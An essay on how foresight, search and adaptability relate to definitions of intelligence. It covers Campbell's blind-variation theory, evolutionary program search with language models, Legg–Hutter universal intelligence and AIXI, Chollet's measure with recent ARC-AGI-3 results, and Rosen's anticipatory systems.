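The psychologist Donald Campbell published the argument in 1960 and extended it in 1974. His last paper, *From Evolutionary Epistemology Via Selection Theory to a Sociology of Scientific Validity* (1997), reprints the core of it. In outline, it goes as follows:

1. A real gain in knowledge goes beyond anything that one could have deduced from earlier knowledge.
2. Only earlier knowledge can guide a trial. Insofar as a gain goes beyond that knowledge, nothing guided the trial that led to it, and the successful trials were as blind as the failures.
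3. Sight, memory and thought save creatures from having to try everything in the world, but these shortcuts contain knowledge that came from earlier blind trials.
4. The shortcuts also involve blind trials of their own, which use some cheap substitute for moving about or risking one's life.

So foresight requires variation and selection to build its model of the world, and again each time it uses the model. A blind person exploring a room with a cane is a simple case. The person finds the furniture with the cane instead of walking into it. The cane's movements are still trials, and the person learned to use it through earlier trials. In thought, imagined acts take the place of the cane's movements.

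The argument is attractive because it explains how foresight could arise in a world that had none. If a creature's knowledge explains its good guesses, the knowledge still has to be explained, and Campbell's answer does not require an earlier, wiser creature. Bickhard and Campbell, in *Variations in Variation and Selection*, describe variation and selection as the best form of explanation wherever one thing fits another.

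Gary Cziko's *Universal Selection Theory*, a chapter of a book in defence of Campbell, considers cases of fit that seem to involve no selection. A locksmith can push a blank key into a lock and cut it along the marks the lock leaves, without making any wrong keys. A computer that receives a copy of a program can do new things at once. Cziko replies that both cases only pass on existing information, and that the program's author got it working by trial and error. This is convincing for the program, but less so for measurement in general. Someone who weighs a rock on a spring scale learns a number that nobody knew before, without first trying and rejecting others. Campbell could say that people invented scales by trial and error, but that defends only his claim about where shortcuts come from. His claim that each shortcut still contains blind trials of its own looks wrong for the scale.

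Most of the dispute has been about the word "blind". In *Darwinian 'blind' hypothesis formation revisited*, Kronfeldner (2010) separates three meanings, which the lock example can illustrate. Trials are random if every code is equally likely to be tried. They are undirected if a code's chance of opening the lock has no influence on whether the thief tries it. They are unjustified if the thief does not know in advance that the code will work. If the thief tries dates first because owners like to use them, the trials are neither random nor undirected, but they are still unjustified.

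When biologists call mutation blind, they mean that it is undirected. Mutation would be directed only if a gene were more likely to change from one form to another than to change back *because* the second form was fitter. Mutations are not all equally likely, since ultraviolet light raises the mutation rate and some stretches of DNA mutate more than others, but a mutation's usefulness does not make it more likely.

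Kronfeldner argues that people's knowledge influences which ideas they have, as well as how they judge them. The chemist August Kekulé's knowledge of chemistry helped him come up with the idea that the benzene molecule is a ring, and he then used the same knowledge to judge it. Experts' guesses are generally better than novices'. The experiments Kronfeldner cites do not support the suggestion by Campbell's defenders that the unconscious mind shuffles ideas blindly and lets only the promising ones through. A longer break from a problem did not by itself make a sudden insight more likely, but getting stuck and then coming across a useful clue by chance did.

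Campbell later said that by "blind" he meant unjustified. This saves the premise, but Kronfeldner objects that it also makes the premise trivial, because it then means only that people have ideas that may turn out to be wrong. Simonton (2022), in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, accepts something close to this reading and turns it into a formula. Let p be the initial probability of an idea, u its usefulness, and v how far its author knows that usefulness beforehand, all between 0 and 1. The idea's creativity is (1 − p) × u × (1 − v), and it is blind to the extent that v is low. When James Watson was fitting together models of the four DNA bases and knew that one of four pairings had to work, v was about 0.25 for each. Simonton also defines "sightedness" as p × u × v, so an idea with p and v of 0.5 and a u of 1 scores 0.25 for both creativity and sightedness.

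Under these definitions, very creative ideas are necessarily very blind, so no experiment could show otherwise. Simonton grants that this looks like a tautology, and points to the theory's other predictions, such as those about the course of creative careers. Still, we cannot tell from the definitions whether knowledge guides people towards good ideas. An inventor with an excellent sense of where to look and an inventor who picks ideas at random could have the same v for the idea that finally works.

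A better defence of Campbell is that guidance is itself a product of earlier selection. Earlier discoveries limit later guesses, just as a half-evolved wing limits what the limb can evolve into next. Kronfeldner accepts this history but argues that the two processes work differently. Tall trees affect which giraffes survive, but not which mutations giraffes have. In thinking, the knowledge people use to judge an idea also helps them produce it. So Campbell may well be right about where foresight comes from but wrong that it works by undirected trials.

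### AlphaEvolve and informed variation

In software, unlike in people, it is possible to switch off the knowledge and leave the trials. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind (2025) announced in May 2025, is a program that evolves other programs. As *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) explains, it keeps a population of candidate programs, has language models propose changes to them, scores the results automatically, and feeds the best ones into later rounds. Google DeepMind tried it on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known solution in roughly 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%. The Zarankiewicz project built on the same kind of loop to look for grids of zeros and ones with as many ones as possible and no forbidden pattern.

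A language model has been trained on a large amount of code, so the edits it proposes are more likely to be useful than random ones. They are still unjustified in Campbell's sense, because nobody knows which of them will work until the evaluator has run them.

DeepMind's researchers tested the system's parts by removing or replacing them. Results got worse when the model received the same starting program every time, with no evolution, and when the researchers used only a small language model. Both the evolutionary loop and the model's knowledge therefore seemed to matter, although replacing a strong model with a weak one doesn't show how well random edits would work.

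Later comparisons make the loop look less important. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) compared evolutionary systems with two much simpler methods on the same budget. One samples many independent programs from a language model and keeps the best. The other generates programs in batches, showing the model some of the programs that ran successfully before each new batch. In every setting, at least one of the simple methods matched or beat the purpose-built system, though having two of them slightly favours the simple approach. Changing the possibility space made more difference than changing the search method, because it changed how good the best available solution was.

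*DeltaEvolve* (2026) seems to show the opposite. It compared a standard AlphaEvolve loop with one that hid the scores from the model and one that showed the model randomly chosen earlier programs with their scores. Performance collapsed with the random programs, while hiding the scores mattered much less. The results may conflict because the model imitates what it sees, which would make a prompt full of mediocre programs worse than a prompt with none. In that case, selection helps mainly by supplying good examples. A result in *CodeEvolve* (2025) fits this explanation. Versions that showed the model two or three other solutions as inspiration beat AlphaEvolve's published result, while versions that relied only on a solution's own ancestors did not.

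The most recent of these comparisons also gives little reason to think that a long line of descent is essential. *Discovering Practical Algorithms for Least Squares using Language Models* (2026) looked for faster ways of fitting equations to data. The researchers used 200 generations in total, either in a single run or divided among two, five or ten fresh starts. On the task most sensitive to small errors, all four arrangements performed similarly, with the single long run and the ten short ones doing best. The scores during evolution were also noisy, because many programs were running on the same machine, and the winners often changed when the researchers retested them.

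Improving the proposals can help when running more rounds does not. In *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025), 100 rounds of pure evolution raised a score only from 0.791 to 0.797, while adding a stage that researches the problem before coding produced clear improvements. But requiring the model to justify its proposals does not necessarily improve them. The system in *The Little Scientist* (2026) had to state a hypothesis and a prediction for every change and compare the prediction with the result, and it performed no better than a minimal loop.

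All of these systems, including the one that only samples, run their candidates and keep the good ones. The experiments therefore support Campbell's claim that selection is necessary, but count against his claim that variation must be blind. Principia Cybernetica's *The trial-and-error method* similarly says of evolution in general that the success of Darwin's theory shows blind variation is enough, not that it is necessary.

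Campbell could reply that the model's knowledge of code came from programmers who had learned it by trial and error. Principia Cybernetica's *The Principle of Blind Variation* similarly postulates that earlier blind trials can explain every case of guidance. But language models are also trained by backpropagation, a method that calculates which way to change each connection in a network to reduce the error. Cziko concedes that this achieves fit by instruction and not by selection. He adds that such a network can get stuck on a local peak and may then need a new random start. That risk is a good reason to keep some blind variation available, but it supports a much weaker claim than Campbell's.

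### Answers that need no search

The buyer at the lock made no trials, and Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes an extreme version of that case. Block, a philosopher, imagined a machine that can hold an hour's typed conversation on any subject. Its programmers have written down every possible conversation of that length in which one side's remarks all make sense. Each time a judge types something, the machine finds a conversation that begins with everything typed so far and types the next line. The judge could not tell it from an intelligent person, but Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster and that any intelligence in its replies belonged to the programmers.

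Nobody could build Block's machine. If each of 100 turns allowed only ten sensible remarks, there would be 10^100 conversations to store, and the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. Block's point was about the concept of intelligence, so the machine only needs to be logically possible. But because the list would be too large to store, in practice anything that talks sensibly for an hour must be doing something cleverer than looking up its replies, so the conversation is still good evidence of intelligence.

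The machine is a problem for a definition of intelligence as search in two ways. Its replies are extraordinarily rare among all strings of letters, so they score very highly in bits. It also searches, in a sense, since it goes through a list until it finds an entry that matches what the judge has typed so far. But it never compares one reply with another to see which is better.

Human experts also rely on stored answers, and people call them intelligent for it. The chess grandmasters Newell and Simon described looked at fewer positions than the programs of the day because they knew so many patterns. In Simonton's terms, a mathematician who solves a quadratic equation with the standard formula is fully sighted, because the formula comes to mind at once, it works, and the mathematician knows it will. An expert's stored knowledge is more general than that of Block's machine, since the quadratic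 formula covers infinitely many equations and each entry in Block's list covers only one conversation.

Chess networks show how far such knowledge can replace searching. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss et al., 2024) describes a transformer, the type of network behind language models, trained to imitate Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess engine. Stockfish, which combines fast evaluation of positions with deep search, provided about 15 billion scores for the legal moves in positions from 10 million games. The trained network estimates the chance of winning after a given move. A simple program applies the network to every legal move and plays the one with the highest estimate, without working out the opponent's reply. This system reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess.

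The network cannot have done this by memory alone, because almost every game soon reaches a position that nobody has played before. It still depended on search, because it was trained on the results of searches that Stockfish had run in advance. In completely won positions, where several moves got nearly the top score, the network could switch between them without finishing the game, since it had no record of any plan from earlier moves. Ruoss and colleagues used Stockfish to choose the move when this happened.

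*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) went further by aiming for playing strength rather than copying a search engine. Without searching, its network found the only drawing move in a position that depends on a fortress, a defensive set-up that the stronger side cannot break. It also found the long king march that won a famous game for the grandmaster Nigel Short. Because these positions were hand-picked, they show that the network can find such moves, but not how often it does. Other researchers have found signs of look-ahead inside a chess network, so a program without an explicit search may still contain a hidden one.

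### Process or result

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser solely by its internal process. A system is an optimiser if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score highly on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very reliably, but it is not an optimiser because it does not compare options, although the people who designed it did. Hubinger and colleagues wanted to know when a trained AI system has an objective of its own, so it made sense to base the definition on what happens inside the system.

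As a definition of intelligence, this would correctly exclude the bottle cap, the buyer and Block's machine. It would also exclude the plant, the missile that steers by formula, and the grandmaster who sees the right move at once. It would include the dialler who starts at 000000 and works upwards, and it would count someone who learned enough to stop searching as less intelligent than before.

The definition also classifies chess networks oddly, since it could count one as intelligent and another as not even when they choose the same moves. The program that scores about thirty legal moves and plays the best one does search, though only among thirty candidates. Ruoss and colleagues also trained networks to output a move directly, and these do not search unless a search is hidden inside them.

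A definition by result treats them alike. It can also cover experts, plants and lineages without examining their internal workings, which was much of the appeal of defining intelligence as search. But it must also include the buyer and perhaps the bottle cap. It does not distinguish foresight from other kinds of anticipation either, because a bird that inherits the habit of flying south and a traveller who has read the weather forecast both leave in time.

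Demski suggested inventing a measure of "control power" that gives a bottle cap a very low score and a thermostat a high one, whether or not they search. An observer can see the difference by changing the temperature of the room and watching what happens, without opening up the thermostat. The same approach works on the thieves. If the owner changes the code, the buyer's piece of paper is useless, but the dialler starts again. If someone changed how the knight moves in chess, a program that searches could look ahead under the new rule as soon as its list of legal moves was correct, even if its judgement of positions suffered. A network trained on the old rule would keep scoring moves as if that rule still applied.

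Changing the code would not distinguish the dialler from the planner, because both can find the new one. To tell them apart, the owner would have to install an alarm that goes off after one wrong code. The dialler would then have almost no chance of getting in, but the planner still could, having made all the wrong attempts on paper.

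## Adaptability: doing well anywhere and learning the unfamiliar

The buyer fails when the code changes because someone else worked out the old one. "Adaptation" can refer to a product, like the code the buyer has, or to the process that produced it. As a product, an adaptation is a trait that suits an environment, such as a polar bear's thick fur. As a process, adaptation means coming to suit an environment, as a climber's blood does over several weeks at high altitude. The bear has the right fur for the Arctic without ever having adapted to the cold itself, because its ancestors went through the process. Definitions of intelligence that mention adaptation don't always make clear which sense they use.

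### Two agents at a panel

In a hypothetical task, an agent faces a panel with four buttons, A to D, and a coloured lamp. One button pays a coin at every press, and the other three never pay. The paying button is B if the lamp is red, D if it is green and A if it is blue. The agent gets ten practice presses and then ninety that count.

The briefed agent carries a card with these three answers, and presses A if the lamp is any other colour. The learner has no card, so it tries the buttons in order until one pays, and then stays with that button. Both agents earn 90 coins out of 90 on the red, green and blue panels. On a fourth panel, the lamp is yellow and C pays, so the briefed agent presses A and earns nothing, while the learner earns 90 again.

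The measures based on search do badly here. Both agents score 2 bits of optimisation power on each of the first three panels, for picking one button out of four. Search efficiency (K) distinguishes them but gives the briefed agent the higher score. Random pressing takes four presses on average to hit the paying button, or 12 for the three panels. The learner needs 7 and the briefed agent needs 3, so K is 0.23 for the learner and 0.60 for the briefed agent. On the yellow panel the briefed agent never reaches the goal and has no finite K, but K can be calculated without including a yellow panel.

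### Reward in every computable environment

An obvious remedy is to include every panel, and every other kind of environment too. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, began with definitions of human intelligence by psychologists, many of which stress learning and adjusting to new situations. They concluded that such definitions imply an environment that the individual does not fully know in advance. In short, they take an agent to be more intelligent the better it reaches its goals across many different environments, and they turned this idea into a formula:

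Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in E

The agent, π, is a rule that takes the history so far and gives the next action, or a probability for each action. The environment, μ, is a rule that takes the same history and gives the probabilities of what the agent will observe next and how much reward it will get. E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer program could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ. ℓ(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes μ, so an environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024 and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million.

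The weights have to shrink because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter give more complex environments smaller weights because intelligent people prefer simple explanations. Asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8, almost everyone answers 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, but its next value is 58. An agent that expects the simpler rule will usually do better in environments weighted this way, although it will sometimes do worse than an agent that guesses 58.

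The formula has no term for learning, but it captures learning indirectly because it sums performance over many environments, and the agent does not know at the outset which one it is in. Suppose two equally simple environments look the same, but one rewards pressing left and the other rewards pressing right. An agent that always presses left gets all the reward in the first and none in the second, while an agent that tries both and keeps to whichever is rewarded gets nearly all of it in both. With enough environments in the sum, an agent can only score highly by using early observations to work out what kind of environment it is in. In Legg and Hutter's example, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player if someone changed the rules of chess, while Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers intervened.

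An agent that learns slowly misses out on reward while it learns. In an example from Legg and Hutter, one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per step, while another explores for 80 steps at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 per step. The explorer is behind until step 640 and ahead after that. When each environment's total reward is limited to 1, which agent does better depends on how early the environment gives its rewards.

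AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had described earlier, achieves the highest possible score. At each step it takes all the programs that could have produced its observations and rewards so far, and gives each a weight that halves with every extra bit of length. It then considers every possible plan, including how it would respond to each possible observation, and calculates each plan's expected reward by averaging over the weighted programs. It takes the first action of the best plan, sees what happens, discards the programs that predicted something else, and starts again. Υ is a weighted sum of expected rewards over environments, which equals the expected reward in a single mixed environment with the same weights. AIXI maximises Υ because it is defined to maximise expected reward in that mixture.

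AIXI also searches exhaustively, through programs to work out which environment it is in and through plans to decide what to do. This theory's ideal of adaptability therefore gives some support to the idea that intelligence is search, but only for a searcher with unlimited time.

On the panels, Υ ranks the learner higher, because E contains the yellow panel and countless others. But the score depends only on reward, so a long enough card could also score well. Since the total reward is limited, nearly all of AIXI's score comes from a finite number of steps. An agent can have only finitely many different experiences in those steps, so a finite list could give AIXI's action for each of them. Like Block's conversation machine, an agent that looked up its actions in such a list would not work anything out, yet with a long enough list it could score arbitrarily close to the maximum. Υ tests for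 adaptation as a product, in all environments at once, and the test depends on nobody being able to write the list.

### The choice of machine

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly either. To show that a 100-bit program is the shortest for some environment, one would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those keep running without giving an answer, and no general method can determine whether they ever will. AIXI is impossible to build for the same reason. Υ may still be useful, since many useful quantities can only be estimated. In 2011 Legg and Joel Veness estimated scores for several learning programs by running them in a sample of randomly generated environments.

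The weights are a worse problem, because the length of a program depends on the language. For any two general-purpose languages, the lengths differ by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of a translator between them. In many parts of mathematics one can ignore such a constant, but here it is in an exponent, so a difference of 100 bits changes a weight by a factor of 2^100.

One can exploit this by taking any language, putting a 1 in front of all its programs, and letting the single digit 0 stand for a chess tournament. The new language can express everything the old one could, but chess now has a weight of one half, and everything else shares the other half. A good chess program that can do nothing else would outscore many all-round learners. Bill Hibbard showed in 2009 that the measure is biased in this way unless one restricts the choice of machine.

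Jan Leike and Hutter himself went further in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015). They constructed languages in which the simplest environments give zero reward forever after any departure from a chosen policy. If that policy is to do nothing, an AIXI that uses such a language will do nothing as long as this continues to earn some reward. It never tries another action, so it never sees evidence that departing from the policy is safe. They concluded that Legg–Hutter intelligence is entirely subjective. An AIXI that uses one language can score near the bottom of a scale based on another, while a simple program can score near the top.

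A defender can reply that these languages are contrived, and that in a natural one, with a few basic instructions, no one-digit command would stand for a chess tournament. This is reasonable, but nobody has found a definition of "natural" that singles out one language. The AIXI that sits still is more instructive, because it considers every computable environment and updates its beliefs flawlessly, yet cannot adapt. Its initial assumptions keep it from getting the experience that would change them.

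### No method adapts to everything

Some starting assumptions are unavoidable. According to the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready proved in 1997, all search methods that never try the same candidate twice perform equally well when averaged evenly over all possible objective functions on a finite possibility space.

An example with three closed boxes shows why. Each box contains either 0 or 1, so there are eight ways to fill them, and a searcher who wants to find a 1 may open two. One searcher always opens the first and second boxes. Another opens the first, then the second if the first contained a 1, or the third if it contained a 0. Both find a 1 in six of the eight cases, as does anyone else who opens two boxes. If all eight cases count equally, the contents of the first box give no information about the other two, so using them to choose the next box doesn't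 improve the chance of finding a 1.

The six-dial lock with the display has a million codes and seven possible scores, so there are 7^1,000,000 possible objective functions. Only a million of these count correct digits, one for each code that could open the lock. The hill climber's average of 28 tries depends on the display using one of that million. Averaged over all the possible functions, climbing towards higher scores is no better than climbing towards lower ones.

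The no-free-lunch theorem rules out an ability to adapt that doesn't depend on assumptions about the world, but it doesn't show that adaptability is an illusion. Almost all the functions in its even average are patternless lists of scores that can't be described much more briefly than by writing them out, and a world like that would contain nothing to learn. Legg and Hutter's weights are one way to depart from the even average, though Hibbard proved a no-free-lunch result for a finite version of their measure too.

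The learner at the panel assumes that a button that has paid will go on paying. On a panel that pays only when an agent presses a different button from the last one, the learner would earn a coin on its first press and nothing afterwards. An agent that cycled through A, B, C and D without learning anything would earn a coin every time. So if adaptability means coming to do well in environments for which an agent was not prepared, "not prepared" can only mean lacking preparation for that particular environment, because the agent always needs some more general preparation.

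### Too little knowledge and too little time

Wang defines intelligence as adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources, which emphasises the process. The insufficiency has three parts. The system has finite processing capacity. It works in real time, so a new task can arrive at any moment and may have a deadline. It is also open to tasks and information of any content, including information that contradicts its beliefs. Adapting means using past experience to deal with the future, even though the future may not be similar.

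By this standard the briefed agent shows no intelligence on any panel, including the three where it earns every coin. The learner shows a little because it learns from experience, but it hardly meets the requirement of being open to tasks of any content, since it could not handle a panel with a dial. AIXI, which gets the highest score on Legg and Hutter's measure, falls outside Wang's concept because it has unlimited capacity and no deadlines. A list of AIXI's answers falls outside it too.

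Wang also treats failure differently. The learner's policy fails on the panel that rewards only changes, but for Wang an intelligent system can fail if its experience misled it or its time ran out. Legg and Hutter give a similar example, in which someone lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each, handing over the note after every yes. A sensible player soon says yes every time, without knowing that a yes in the 13th round means being shot. A player not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might say no in that round and survive, so the more intelligent player can do worse. Legg and Hutter deal with this by averaging over many environments, while Wang judges how the system used what it knew.

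When Dagmar Monett and Colin Lewis asked several hundred people, many of them AI researchers, to rate published definitions, Wang's received the most agreement of those for machine intelligence. This is good evidence that it meets Carnap's first requirement, similarity to the existing concept, at least as specialists use it. It is weaker evidence that the definition is exact. The definition provides no numerical measure, and it doesn't settle which of two systems is more intelligent if one learns faster and the other copes with a wider range of tasks.

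### Skill per unit of experience

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) tries to measure how efficiently a system uses its existing knowledge and new experience to acquire new skills. Chollet argues that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce any level of skill with built-in knowledge or training data. The psychologist Herbert Woodrow had proposed a similar idea in the 1920s, "the capacity to acquire capacity".

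Leaving out some weights, a system's score for learning a task is:

generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Intelligence is the average of this over a range of tasks. Chollet defines priors, experience and generalisation difficulty by the lengths of programs. Priors are the part of the solution that the system has before it starts. Experience is the relevant information it receives while learning. Generalisation difficulty is the part of the solution that cannot be derived from the simplest program that handles the training examples. If that program also passes the test, the difficulty is zero.

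The briefed agent does badly on this measure because its card contains the whole solution to three panels. The learner gets no credit either, because the button that pays in practice also pays in the test, so it doesn't have to generalise. To get credit, an agent might have to face a panel where the paying button moves one place to the right after practice, and work this out from having seen it happen on other panels. Chollet's measure is therefore stricter than the everyday idea of learning, and it would exclude much of what animals do when they learn where the food is.

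Ng (2025), in *On the Definition of Intelligence*, argues instead that intelligence does not require learning. Ng defines it as the ability to produce further examples of a concept from given ones, so a system that relies on memorised answers can qualify. By this definition, both agents are equally intelligent on the first three panels. Ng assigns the difference between them to a separate dimension, the capacity to move from one set of competences to another, and places Chollet's measure there. This distinction is clear, but most of the psychologists whom Legg and Hutter quote were trying to define that capacity when they defined intelligence.

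Ng's example of intelligence without learning is a language model with frozen parameters that always gives the same output for the same input. Such a model can still be part of a system that learns, if the system stores what it finds out in files. The game-playing agents in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) do not train any parameters on the games they face. They test guesses about a game's rules with short runs of actions, and keep files of the rules they have confirmed, the guesses they have ruled out and scripts they can reuse.

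### ARC-AGI

Those games come from ARC-AGI, a series of tests that Chollet started in 2019 to put the definition into practice. A puzzle in the first version shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require only basic ideas about objects, numbers and shapes, which is meant to make comparisons between people and machines roughly fair. As late as March 2026, language models that answered immediately did poorly even on this first version, while models that first reasoned about each puzzle did well.

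The newest version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of turn-based games without instructions. A player has to find out what the actions do, how the objects behave and what counts as winning. The score depends on how far the player gets and how many actions it uses, because the number of actions measures how much experience it needed. When ARC Prize (2026), the organisation behind the tests, launched the games on 25 March 2026, humans scored 100% and the leading AI systems scored 0.26%.

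That gap closed within six months. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 99.9% for the model. At its highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. The baseline came from about 500 members of the public. For each level, it was the median number of actions among those who completed it, so people who gave up did not make it easier to beat. ARC Prize had expected machines to need many more actions than people even once they could finish the games. By late November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%.

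These scores depend heavily on memory. Astra's 99.9% came from a set-up that preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next. In the standard set-up, where a model keeps only the notes it writes, Astra's best score was 62.7%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol also improved once it could retain its reasoning and condense long histories. In *ARC Prize 2026*, Faisal (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 70.3% in the standard set-up, behind Claude Fable 5.2 at 81.2%. The standard set-up is better for comparing models from different companies, but the set-up with memory seems fairer for comparing machines with people, since the human players could remember their reasoning between moves.

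The results are strong evidence of adaptation as a process. Astra was not given the rules and worked them out in fewer moves than most people. How far this ability extends is less clear. ARC Prize notes that the games are deterministic with fixed goals, unlike much of the real world, and does not regard a perfect score as proof of general intelligence. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the model impressive but considered its robustness the key open question and expected it to have trouble with open-ended tasks. ARC Prize plans a fourth version for early 2027 to test whether systems can invent new ideas.

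A score on ARC-AGI-3 is also only an approximation of Chollet's measure. Counting actions covers the experience a system has during a game, but not the priors in the denominator, which include whatever useful knowledge the model brings from training. The test uses unfamiliar games to limit the effect of priors, but does not measure them. Someone who has played a thousand puzzle games will learn the next one quickly, and the number of actions alone cannot show how much of that speed comes from the earlier games.

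### Learning as a search one level up

K can be repaired to favour the learner by replacing the red, green and blue panels with one that has an unknown lamp, where each of the four buttons is equally likely to be the right one. Random pressing still takes four presses on average. The learner takes 2.5, which gives a K of 0.20, and the briefed agent has no finite K, because three times out of four it never finds the button. K then measures how well a method finds the right button when nobody knows the answer in advance, which is close to what people mean by learning efficiently.

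In harder cases, the candidates are hypotheses about how the environment works. AIXI goes through all of them. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe a program that does something similar with little computation and no neural network. Given an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, it runs an evolutionary search for short programs that reproduce the example grids, using built-in pattern detectors to decide what to try. It solves 13.33% of the public evaluation puzzles, far below the best language models, but costs $0.000035 per puzzle. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) identify the defining theme of the 2025 competition as the "refinement loop", which also improves a program for a single puzzle step by step. In one set-up where it could run code, GPT-6 Astra searched for a model of a game with guards and patrols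 by writing a maze solver, adding rules for combat and for the patrols' movements, and checking its predictions against what happened. It then searched within that model for a way to win.

So learning can be a search through hypotheses, but learning efficiency differs from search efficiency because a learner can need little experience and still use a lot of computation. Two players might each master a game in 50 actions, one after considering ten hypotheses and the other after considering a billion. They get the same score under Chollet's formula, which includes experience but not computation, even though the second player searched a hundred million times as many hypotheses. AIXI is the extreme case, making the best possible use of every observation but needing infinite computation. Astra's run at 99.9% cost $18,817, while ARC Prize estimates that a human brain uses less than a tenth of a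 cent's worth of electricity per game. That difference would count against Astra under Wang's definition, but it doesn't affect the number of actions.

A second difference is that priors raise K, which is why the card raised the briefed agent's score on the first three panels, but lower Chollet's measure, because his formula divides by them. One could therefore describe Chollet's measure as the efficiency of a search over hypotheses, where experience is the only resource counted and the searcher's score is reduced for its head start. The description is accurate, but it requires a language for stating the hypotheses, and the no-free-lunch theorem implies that a great deal depends on which language is chosen. One could search for a good language too, but only among languages one could already describe.

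### Bacteria and migrating birds

Critics argue that adaptation is far too broad to define intelligence. Bacteria live almost everywhere, and migrating birds arrive where the food is. Legg and Hutter note that if success were measured by survival or number of offspring, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth. Ng's definition has this problem, because it explicitly counts a species that reproduces itself as showing a form of intelligence. Chen cites the psychologist Robert Sternberg's view that all intelligent behaviour contributes in some way to biological adaptation. Even if this is true, it does not follow that everything that contributes to adaptation is intelligent, since thick fur contributes too.

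The usual reply is that the definition concerns the process, and that fur and instincts are products. An experiment with migrating starlings, published by A. C. Perdeck in 1958, shows the difference. Perdeck caught thousands of starlings in the Netherlands during their autumn migration and released them in Switzerland. The young birds, on their first journey, kept to a single fixed direction that would have been right from the Netherlands, and many ended up in southern France and Spain. The adults had learned something on earlier journeys that still worked from a place where they had never been, and they corrected their course towards their usual winter quarters.

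This reply is harder to apply to bacteria, because some of them adjust within their lifetime. *E. coli* makes the enzymes for digesting lactose when lactose is present and glucose, which it prefers, has run out. But it inherited this switch from ancestors that had met both sugars, so it resembles the briefed agent, whose card has different entries for different lamps. Adaptability would require it to cope with something its ancestors had never met. A population of bacteria may manage that over many generations through mutation and selection, but then the lineage adapts rather than the individual. The flatworms that grew barium-tolerant heads are a harder case, because individual worms coped with the barium, and it is still unclear whether they found a new solution or used an old one.

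Another reply is that bacteria do have some intelligence, but very little. Legg and Hutter's measure gives a score above zero to anything that gets some reward in some environment. This avoids drawing an arbitrary line, but it also gives a thermostat a score. Chen objects instead that adaptation leaves out the future.

If intelligence requires adaptability rather than adaptation in general, some birds qualify for a better reason than their migrations. Ng mentions pigeons that learned within 15 to 30 days to recognise breast cancer in images of tissue, with up to 95% accuracy, which their ancestors never needed to do. With the flatworm, or a language model trained on much of the internet, it is much harder to find out what the past had already prepared it for.

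## Telling foresight from instinct and habit

An animal that prepares for something before it happens may be acting from instinct, habit or foresight. An instinct is a response that the animal inherited because it helped its ancestors, and a habit is one that it learned because something good used to follow. Foresight requires the animal to represent possible futures and use them to choose what to do. Researchers cannot observe this process directly, so they have to infer it from behaviour.

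### Anticipatory systems

In *Anticipatory Systems*, the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen (2012; first edition 1985) began with a strict definition, in which a system is anticipatory if its present changes depend on future circumstances. Scientists rule out such systems because causes come before their effects, yet organisms seem to behave this way all the time. Rosen therefore proposed a second definition, in which an anticipatory system contains a predictive model of itself or its surroundings and changes its state now according to what the model predicts for later. Causes still come before effects under this definition, because the system responds to a prediction that already exists rather than to the future event.

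The difference from an ordinary reactive system is easy to write down. Let x(t) be everything about the system and its surroundings that can affect its next move:

reactive: x(t+1) = f(x(t))

anticipatory: x(t+1) = f(x(t), x̂(t+k))

Here x̂(t+k) is the prediction, made at time t, of how things will be k steps later. The system must calculate this from what it has at time t, so x̂(t+k) = m(x(t)) for some model m. Substituting that into the second line gives f(x(t), m(x(t))), which depends only on x(t). For every anticipatory system, there is therefore a reactive one that behaves identically.

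Suppose one person sees dark clouds, concludes that it will probably rain, and takes an umbrella, while another simply follows the rule "dark clouds, take umbrella". They carry umbrellas on the same days unless something interferes with the first person's prediction. If a trustworthy forecaster announces that today's clouds will pass, for example, the first person can leave the umbrella at home that same morning, but the second will still take one because the rule depends only on the clouds.

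Rosen thought that much, if not most, biological behaviour relies on models in this sense, from molecules upwards, and he did not require the models to be good. His concept is therefore broader than foresight, because a system can act on a single built-in prediction without comparing the likely outcomes of different actions.

### Four tests

One sign of foresight is that an animal copes with a situation new to both it and its ancestors. Neither instinct nor habit can include a response specific to such a situation, although a response to a similar one may carry over.

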